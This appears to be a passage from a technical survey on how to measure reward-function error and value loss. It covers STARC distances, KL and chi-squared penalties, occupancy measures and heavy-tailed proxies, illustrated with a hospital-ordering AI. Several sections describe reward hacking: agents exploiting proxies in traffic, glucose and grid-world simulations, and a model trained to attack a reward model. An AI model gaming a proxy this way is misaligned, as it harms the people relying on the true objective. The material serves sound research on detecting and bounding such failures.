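The estimates put the reward functions in the right order, but they placed a reward function equivalent to the true one nearly halfway between the true one and its opposite. Skalse and colleagues suggest this happened because the estimation method adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive, but that doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low. A simpler possibility is that sampling noise made every pair look less related than it was, which would pull all the distances toward 1.41. Either way, one could use these estimates to choose among candidate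 reward functions, but not to calculate a limit on regret.

### From a distance to a decision

STARC's guarantee concerns the worst pair of policies, and a real agent may never move between those two. The proxy (9, 0, 6) is uncorrelated with the hospital's reward and lies at a distance of 1.41 from it, yet an agent that maximizes the proxy buys from North and has no regret. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines a narrower measure, the largest loss among the policies optimal for the proxy. This measure suits an agent that optimizes the proxy fully, but it ignores the policies the agent follows before it reaches an optimum.

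Most pairs of reward functions are also about equally far apart. After standardizing, a reward function in the random problems has 32 × 3 = 96 independent dimensions. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a correlation within about 0.1 of zero, so the distance between them is typically between 1.34 and 1.48. The distance can help identify a proxy that is nearly right, but it is little help in judging which of two badly wrong proxies would do more harm.

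STARC distances depend on the environment, so they can become outdated when it changes. Suppose one reward function gives 10 for a timely delivery and 0 for a late one, while another gives 9 for either. Both average 9 for the supplier that delivers on time nine times in ten. If that supplier starts delivering on time only half the time, the first average falls to 5 and the second stays at 9. The two reward functions were equivalent before the change, but the best supplier may now differ between them.

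The largest obstacle is that all these distances require the true reward function, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. If an evaluator can build a stand-in within a known distance ε of the true reward, then a proxy's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. Evaluators can also group the reward functions learned by different methods and trust the larger groups more. But methods that learn from the same people can share mistakes. If every rater overlooks waste in the stockroom, all the learned reward functions may fail to penalize it.

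Researchers who do have a true reward sometimes use a simpler comparison. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) checks how similarly the learned and true reward functions rank a large set of recorded runs, because training an agent for each candidate would take too much compute. If those runs aren't varied enough, the comparison can miss differences between the reward functions, just as the expert's transitions missed the remote spot in the maze.

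### Inferring preferences from behavior

Distances between reward functions have also been useful in theoretical work on inferring a person's preferences from their actions. This requires a model of how preferences lead to behavior, and every such model is at least slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a STARC distance to study whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function.

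Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions, the standard methods can't guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large error, but smaller than they suggest when they describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

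Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. Suppose a hospital buyer has a discount factor of 0.96 and the observer assumes 0.95. Adding 0.96Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the buyer's reward function wouldn't change what the buyer does, so the observer would infer the same preferences with or without it. But for an agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.95, the added term equals 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which doesn't affect behavior, plus 0.01Φ(s′), which rewards the agent for reaching states where Φ is high. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this reward can outweigh everything else in the buyer's reward function.

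Small errors in observing the behavior itself can be worse. Suppose one buyer slightly prefers North to South, another slightly prefers South to North, and both choose somewhat randomly. If the first picks North 50.1% of the time and the second 49.9%, an observer would need to see very many orders to tell them apart, even though their standardized reward functions are exact opposites. But an observer who knows the buyers' exact choice probabilities can misjudge how strongly reward affects their choices and still rank all policies correctly.

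These are worst-case results, and they allow the person to have almost any reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid part of the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out. Their longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments from 2021 in which wrong models of behavior caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced them.

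## Why differences in actions predict value loss poorly

Unlike measuring the distance between objectives, comparing policies directly doesn't require the principal's true reward function. The hospital can show its staff and the AI the same stock levels, prices and patient lists, and measure how differently they order.

### Action divergence and occupancy

*Action divergence* is a general name for measures of how differently two policies choose in the same situation. One is the *total variation* distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all actions and halves the result:

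$$D_{TV}(s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\big|$$

It is 0 if the policies choose identically and 1 if they have no action in common. The other is the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when the agent's policy picks the action:

$$D_{KL}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If the staff buy from North half the time and the AI buys from North 80% of the time, the total variation is 0.3 and the KL divergence is 0.19 nats. Swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence to 0.22 nats. In the original order, the KL divergence is infinite if the AI ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes, even if the action is harmless.

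The KL divergence between two policies' probabilities for entire runs equals the sum of their divergences at each step, averaged over the situations the agent reaches, because the environment's own probabilities cancel.

The *occupancy measure* describes where a policy leads. It gives the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\frac{p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots}$$

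Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. The denominator equals 1/(1 − γ) and makes the shares sum to 1. A policy's value depends only on these shares and the rewards, so two policies with the same occupancy measure are equally good for every principal.

Action divergence is attractive because measuring it doesn't require knowing what the principal wants. Language models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a developer can compute the divergence exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as easy to calculate and optimize, and developers who train models on human feedback commonly penalize KL divergence from the original model. The divergence would be harder to compute for the hospital, because its staff place one order a day and nobody records the probabilities of the orders they might have placed.

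### Two agents over 100 steps

Suppose the hospital has to place 100 orders, with no discounting. Two warehouses sell identical bandages at the same price, and the staff choose between them by tossing a coin. Agent A always uses the first warehouse. Its KL divergence from the staff's policy is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats per order, or 69 nats in total, but its value loss is zero.

Agent B chooses exactly as the staff do, except at one step where a buyer can cancel the contract with the only maker of a rare drug. The maker then closes, which costs the hospital 1,000. The staff cancel by accident one time in a thousand, and B cancels one time in ten. Its total KL divergence is

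$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999}\approx 0.37$$

and its expected loss relative to the staff is 100 − 1 = 99.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Total KL divergence (nats) | 69 | 0.37 |
| Total variation, added over all steps | 50 | 0.099 |
| Expected value loss | 0 | 99 |

Both measures put the harmless agent much further from the staff than the harmful one. Rescaling the total KL divergence doesn't fix this, because any score that rises with it will also rank A as worse.

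### The performance difference lemma

An exact formula for value loss explains the table. Let $V_0(s)$ be the principal value of following the reference policy from state s, and let $Q_0(s,a)$ be the value of taking action a in s and following the reference policy after that:

$$Q_0(s,a)=R_P(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_0(s')\big]$$

The difference $Q_0(s,a)-V_0(s)$ is the *advantage* of the action, or how much better it is than what the reference policy would do on average. Averaged over the next state, the one-step losses of the car at the red light are advantages with the sign reversed. Those losses add up to the whole value loss, because each $V_0$ cancels at the next step. The discounted advantages along a run of the agent's policy π therefore add up to its gain over the reference policy:

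$$V_P(\pi)-V_P(\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(Q_0(s_t,a_t)-V_0(s_t)\big)\right]$$

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result, now known as the *performance difference lemma*. Since $V_0(s)$ is the average of $Q_0(s,a)$ over the reference policy's actions, one can group the terms by state and write the value loss as

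$$V_P(\pi_0)-V_P(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\big[\pi_0(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big]\,Q_0(s,a)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in s, which is its occupancy measure summed over actions.

The formula multiplies each difference in action probabilities by the value of the action and by how often the agent reaches the situation. Action divergence uses the probabilities but not the values. For agent A, the two warehouses have the same $Q_0$, so the differences of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel at every step. Agent B always reaches a step where the difference is 0.099 and the value gap is 1,000, so its loss is 99.

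### Whose situations count

The weights $d_\pi(s)$ come from the agent's policy, but evaluators often have records only of situations that the reference policy reached. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. If the hospital let the AI place a randomly chosen 1% of orders, stock levels would stay close to what they usually are under the staff, and the average advantage of the AI's choices on past records would predict its effect quite well. If the AI placed every order, it might let insulin run out, and past records may contain no example of how it orders when that happens.

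One of their examples shows how much the situations an agent encounters can change. Fifty states stand in a row with the goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. Starting from the left, an agent that picks actions at random takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal, while one that moves right two-thirds of the time takes 144. The KL divergence between these two policies is 0.23 nats per step, a third of the divergence between agent A and the hospital's staff.

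### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, give a worst-case rate for this effect in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert. Their program learns from situations the expert visited and picks a wrong action in them with probability ε. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the program's total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to order εT². The program has T chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps because it may lead to situations where the program has never seen the expert act.

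Suppose a pharmacy AI has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake each day. The table compares mistakes that ruin one day of good service with mistakes that ruin every remaining day. The last column uses the bound from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), adjusted to reflect that the loss can't exceed T.

| Days | Expected loss, recoverable mistakes | Expected loss, permanent mistakes | Bound: the smaller of T and εT² |
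|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The AI is equally accurate in both columns, but after 1,000 days the losses differ by a factor of 368.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that if one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the program's extra cost is at most uTε. Here ε is now the program's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, and u is an upper bound on the gap in $Q_0$ between the expert's action and any other. This bound is small if an expert can soon correct the mistake, but it can be as large as T if the mistake is permanent.

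The DAgger algorithm lets the program act, asks the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, and retrains it on all the answers so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.* An evaluator can use the same idea by asking staff what they would order given the stock the AI has left on the shelves. This makes the comparison more relevant, but it doesn't reduce the loss from a permanent mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, algorithms that can question the expert do no better than simple copying.

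*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that is stable by itself. The errors grow because of feedback between the system and a slightly wrong policy. Expert data that covers a wide range of situations prevents this growth.

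Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, using a proxy that emphasized the cost of insulin. The policy's doses were usually only slightly lower than the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that no penalty based on the average action divergence per step can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For any such penalty, there is an environment where an agent gains on its proxy even after subtracting the penalty, yet leaves the principal worse off than under the base policy. This holds even if the proxy and the true reward are very highly, but not perfectly, correlated under the base policy.

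The idea behind their proof also applies to the pharmacy. Suppose the hospital has a 0.1% chance each day of permanently losing its license to store medicines under the staff, and a 0.2% chance under the AI. While the hospital has its license, the two policies differ by only 0.0004 nats a day. With a discount factor of 0.999, the discounted share of time with a license falls from about a half under the staff to a third under the AI. If the daily risks shrink in proportion to the gap between the discount factor and 1, the daily divergence approaches zero, but the shares stay close to a half and a third.

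### What action divergence can guarantee

Action divergence does limit value loss if one also knows how much is at stake. Let K be the total KL divergence over a run, and let U_max and U_min be the highest and lowest possible total utilities. The difference in expected utility is at most the range of utilities times the total variation between the policies' distributions of whole runs. *Pinsker's inequality* states that this total variation is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, so

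$$V_P(\pi_0)-V_P(\pi)\le(U_{\max}-U_{\min})\sqrt{K/2}$$

For agent B, with a range of 1,000, the bound is 428, which is a valid warning but more than four times the actual loss. For agent A, the bound is 5.9 times the range. No loss can exceed the range, so the formula is useless once K reaches 2 nats. Long tasks often reach that level through many tiny differences.

When only the average divergence per step is known, the bound is much weaker. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove that if this average is at most ε in the situations the expert reaches, the loss is at most

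$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt\varepsilon$$

where R_max is the largest size of a single reward, and the KL divergence averages over the expert's actions. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) allows for a bad action that ruins all later rewards, and the other for a chance to take such an action at every step. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 283, although no two policies can differ in value by more than 200. To guarantee a loss of at most 20, the average divergence would have to be below 0.0000005 nats. Xu and colleagues give an example with three states, two of which the agent can never leave, to show that the square of 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable in the worst case.

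Similar bounds are important in training language models, where each action is a *token*, a word or part of one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, study systems in which the version of the model that writes the answers differs slightly from the version being trained. The system uses these answers to predict how much an update will improve the model. For an answer of 4,096 tokens, with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token, the classical bound on the error of this prediction is 1,677, although the reward is never more than 1. Their own best bounds for such an answer range from 4.1 to 8.2, depending on which divergences the developer has measured. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the average divergence to derive a bound that grows in proportion to the length of the answer instead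 of its square.

Those figures limit the error of a prediction. The formula with $\sqrt{K/2}$ gives a tighter limit here on value loss itself. The total divergence is at most 0.41 nats, so the two versions' expected rewards differ by at most 0.45. But at 20,000 tokens the formula gives a limit of 1, which rules nothing out.

### Single-step tasks and alarms

Compounding doesn't matter if the agent acts only once. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that action divergence and the divergence between occupancy measures are then equal, because the agent can't influence which situation it faces. They prove the same for KL divergence when a language model writes one answer token by token, because each sequence of tokens leads to a different state and nothing random happens between tokens. The second result covers a chatbot's reply to a single question, but generally not an agent that uses tools or holds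 a conversation.

Divergence doesn't measure the stakes of a decision, even when each agent makes only one. If A only chose a warehouse and B only decided whether to cancel the contract, A's divergence would be 0.69 nats and B's 0.37, but their losses would still be 0 and 99.

Action divergence is easier to defend as an alarm. If the AI chooses exactly as the staff would in every situation it reaches, the lemma guarantees that there is no value loss. A large divergence shows that something has changed, which gives the hospital a reason to investigate. But an alarm set at 1 nat per run would go off for A but not for B, and a threshold low enough to catch B would also flag many harmless habits.

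An alarm could instead use the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any action. This ratio is 100 for B and 2 for A, so a threshold of 10 would separate them. But the alarm would also go off if the AI often chose a harmless box size that the staff almost never use. Technical noise can set it off too. Li and colleagues describe models that process each token with only some of their parts, where a tiny numerical difference can change which parts are used. In their example, two versions of a model give the same token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001.

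The average divergence can also be small even if the AI acts very differently on the days that matter most. Li and colleagues point out that if two policies differ by 1 nat in one situation and agree everywhere else, the expected total divergence equals the probability of that situation. An epidemic with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring during a run would then add only 0.0001 nats, even if the AI's orders during it were disastrous. To detect such orders, the hospital would have to test the AI on a simulated epidemic, and someone would have to decide which of its unusual orders could do serious harm.

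## Policy distances that limit value loss, and where they fail

Comparing occupancy measures instead of actions takes account of where each policy leads. One way to do this is the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

The number is based on the ratio of the agent's share of time in each situation and action to the reference policy's share. It equals the average of this ratio over the agent's own time, minus 1, so a value of 1 means an average ratio of 2.

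By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the agent's average reward per step is at most $\sigma_P\sqrt{\chi^2}$ lower than the reference policy's, where $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of the principal's reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces.

In the earlier example, agent A always buys bandages from the same warehouse, and agent B is too quick to cancel the contract for a rare drug. Suppose B's chance to cancel comes halfway through the 100 orders, the loss of 1,000 is spread evenly over the next 50 orders, at 20 each, and nothing else affects the hospital's reward. Then $\sigma_P$ is about 0.45 under the staff.

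| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of actions, average per step | 0.69 | 0.004 |
| Chi-squared divergence of actions, average per step | 1 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence of occupancy | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Chi-squared divergence of occupancy | 1 | 5.0 |
| Limit on total loss from the row above | 45 | 100 |
| Actual expected loss | 0 | 99 |

Only the chi-squared divergence of occupancy ranks the agents correctly. Its limit on B's value loss is also much closer to the actual loss than the 428 from total KL divergence. But chi-squared divergence still doesn't account for stakes, so harmless choices can raise it too if they are unusual.

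### A proxy that works for ordinary behavior

The limit $\sigma_P\sqrt{\chi^2}$ only bounds the loss. To guarantee a gain, we need to know something about the objective the agent is optimizing. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, assumes that this objective, the proxy, has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces.

Low spending could meet this condition in the pharmacy. When the staff do the ordering, the expensive days are often days when they have to make emergency purchases of something that has run out, so low spending correlates with good care. The correlation no longer holds when an AI saves money by ordering nothing.

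The same thing happened in a traffic simulator where a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under ordinary driving, but the cars trained on the proxy blocked the highway on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely and left everyone on the ramps stuck.

Some earlier definitions required a proxy's error to stay below a fixed limit everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition lets the proxy be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. It also requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward, which excludes unreasonable proxies such as the negative of the true reward.

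Optimizing such a proxy counts as reward hacking only if the result is worse than the base policy. By this definition, the medical model trained with a weak judge did not reward hack on HealthBench, because it stayed above its starting score.

### The guarantee

Write $J_P$ and $\hat J$ for a policy's average true and proxy reward per step, and $\sigma_P$ and $\hat\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

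$$\frac{J_P(\pi)-J_P(\pi_0)}{\sigma_P}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left[\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\,\right]$$

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the proxy's error, which has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. If the proxy rises by more than this, the rest must come from an increase in the true reward.

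Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed, but any loss is at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

The guarantee also soon stops applying in *best-of-N* selection, where a chatbot writes N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The table assumes one prompt, a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed rewards, and it gives gains in standard deviations.

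| Answers to choose from | Chi-squared divergence | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 2.07 | None | 1.66 |

Choosing from more answers keeps helping in this case, but the theorem must hold for any error with the same correlation, including one concentrated in the highest-scoring answers.

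Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

For g = 1 and a divergence of 1, the sharper formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8. But both formulas reach zero when g equals $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the sharper one does not guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

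Neither formula applies if the agent does anything that the base policy never does, because the chi-squared divergence is then infinite and the correlation doesn't cover the new behavior. If a pharmacy AI switches to a better supplier that the staff have never used, the formulas can't guarantee any gain from the switch. They may also fail to guarantee a gain when the agent does nothing new. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side of their theorem is never positive.

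The hospital would also need to know the correlation r, so people would have to score a sample of ordinary days by what the hospital really wants. If r is really 0.5 instead of the estimated 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of only 0.27.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that action-based penalties can't guarantee an improvement. Their proof covers every *f-divergence*, including KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function of the average divergence per step. Making the penalty steeper or replacing KL with chi-squared therefore doesn't provide that guarantee if the penalty still compares only actions.

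### Five tests

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. Two were the traffic simulator and the simulator of diabetes patients' glucose levels. The third was a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In the fourth, they trained a chatbot with a small reward model and scored it with a larger one. The fifth was a simple grid world where a robot had to water tomatoes but also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looked watered.

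The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. For each kind of penalty, it uses the weight that worked best.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
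| Proxy, action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Proxy, occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulator, the action penalties prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. The chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Nearly all of its advantage over the action penalties came from comparing occupancy, since the KL occupancy penalty did almost as well. In the tomato environment, most of the advantage came from using chi-squared instead of KL.

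The pandemic result is much weaker, at 11% of the possible improvement. The proxy there leaves out something that matters, and staying near the base policy doesn't supply the missing information.

These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose each weight by looking at the true reward. A principal who could check the true reward for every candidate would have less need for a proxy. Liu and colleagues instead chose their setting using the worst-case reward they calculated. They ran new tests in the same five environments and report that their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the chi-squared occupancy penalty, while staying competitive on the true reward.

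They also found a practical weakness in the occupancy penalty. Nobody can list every situation in a large environment, so both teams trained a neural network to tell the agent's behavior from the base policy's and used its confidence to estimate the ratio of the two shares. The original method trained this network too little, so some agents still reached situations the base policy never visited, which the theorem excludes. Training the network longer greatly reduced the time agents spent in those situations. In the pandemic and glucose simulators the network detected no such situations, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

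### Chatbots and agents

The chatbot column has no occupancy results because the policy doesn't affect which prompt it gets when it gives a single reply, so the two kinds of distance are equal. An agent's actions do affect what it faces next. A coding agent that is slightly more likely to delete a backup may spend the rest of its task in a situation the base policy almost never reaches. Another agent may edit the same two files as the base policy in the opposite order and produce an identical program.

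How much the two distances differ depends on what counts as a situation. If a situation is the full transcript, including everything the tools returned, only one sequence of actions can lead to it, and the occupancy KL again adds up differences between actions. Agent A's occupancy KL would then be about 35 nats instead of 0.69, because the transcript records every harmless choice of warehouse. To benefit from an occupancy distance, an evaluator has to describe situations by what matters, such as the stock on the shelves or the files on the disk, which again requires some knowledge of what the principal values.

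### When a tiny KL divergence allows unlimited proxy reward

KL divergence uses only the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, while chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. If the agent does something a million times as often as the base policy, KL divergence uses 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much this can matter. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

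A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove this for language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

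Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². It exceeds 1,000,000 once in a trillion times. An agent that raises this probability to 0.00001 and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of

$$0.00001\,\ln\frac{0.00001}{10^{-12}}+0.99999\,\ln\frac{0.99999}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.00015$$

and adds at least 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 to its average proxy reward. By aiming for rarer events, it can gain more and diverge less.

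| Proxy reward above | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence | Average rises by at least | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The effect on the principal depends on the tails of the true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true utility is light-tailed, its average barely changes when the KL divergence is close to zero. The proxy score rises sharply while the principal ends up about where they started, so little value is lost. But the first theorem applies equally to losses. If the harm an agent can do is heavy-tailed, some policy causes an arbitrarily large average loss at almost no KL divergence.

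The limits based on chi-squared divergence can also fail, because they require the reward to have finite variance. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability $1/t^{1.5}$, which makes its variance infinite. An agent can then raise its average reward by at least 100 by making rewards above 100 million more frequent, or by at least 1,000 by making rewards above a trillion more frequent. The chi-squared divergence is 1 in both cases.

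### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for a proxy that is the sum of the true utility and an independent error. If both terms are light-tailed and the true utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty toward zero.

For example, suppose the true utility and the error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best policy with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats raises the proxy by 5 and the true utility by 1. At 10 nats, the gains are 10 and 2. Most of the apparent improvement is error, but the principal always gains something.

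These results depend on the error being independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example without independence, where the error averages zero at every level of true utility but is large when true utility is between −1 and 1 and absent elsewhere. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then mostly finds outcomes in that range with large positive errors. They state that the true utility tends to 0. It should tend to 1, since the better outcomes in that range need less error to reach a high score, but it still doesn't grow without limit.

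Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that selecting outcomes by a proxy can be harmful when the proxy's error depends on the outcome's quality. If the error is normally distributed and its spread is greatest for outcomes of one particular quality, then picking the proxy's top choice from more and more candidates eventually yields outcomes of that quality. If the spread is greatest for the worst outcomes, the principal would do better to choose at random. In one simulation where adding candidates became harmful, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

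Independence seems unlikely for real reward models. Kwa and colleagues point out that if errors were both light-tailed and independent of true reward, the declines in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured could not have happened. They suspect that answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random text. The distribution of Starling's scores for random text was ambiguous.

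Since sampling rarely finds extreme scores, the researchers also searched for texts that Starling would rate as highly as possible. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used that text 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy makes enormous gains while staying very close to the original model. A better search might still have found a text that came closer to that result.

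In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe newer open reward models in common use as also approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made the tails heavier by raising proxy scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, but with penalties based on *Rényi divergence*, it generally rose and leveled off. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalize large probability ratios even more.

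Part of the difference may be due to strictness. Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. Their theorem bounds only how far the proxy score can rise, and it doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t².

In another experiment, they trained a language model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model, with token sequences that didn't have to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary answers but develop a heavier tail once an agent searches for its weaknesses. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise treats the shape of the tail as varying from prompt to prompt.

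The shape of the score distribution may be the wrong thing to test. Gui and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than average, using 13 learned reward models, five tasks and 32 answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answers were correct more often in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and the six failures all involved writing short programs. With a Starling 7B reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs produced a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random.

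The accuracy of the top-scoring answers predicted very well where limiting the number of candidates would improve results, and so did the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly. Both measures require someone to check the answers. The spread of the top scores did not help predict where the limit would improve results.

Such a check covers only as much searching as the evaluator has done. Suppose a reward model is sound except in the top 0.1% of its scores. If we choose the highest-scoring of 32 answers, the flaw can reduce true reward by at most 3.2% of its range, which a small test could easily miss. With 1,000 answers, the possible loss rises to 63%.

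## Average, worst-case and tail measures

Value loss and regret are averages, so they can hide rare disasters. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two ordering AIs, one wasteful and one reckless. The wasteful AI loses 80 on every order compared with the best policy. The reckless AI orders perfectly 999 times in 1,000, but the remaining order loses 80,000, for instance by sending a ward the wrong strength of a drug. Both lose 80 per order on average. We need the distribution of L, the loss on a single order, to tell them apart.

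| Measure | Wasteful AI | Reckless AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 80 | 80 |
| Worst-case loss | 80 | 80,000 |
| Probability of losing more than 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Probability of losing more than 50 | 1 | 0.001 |
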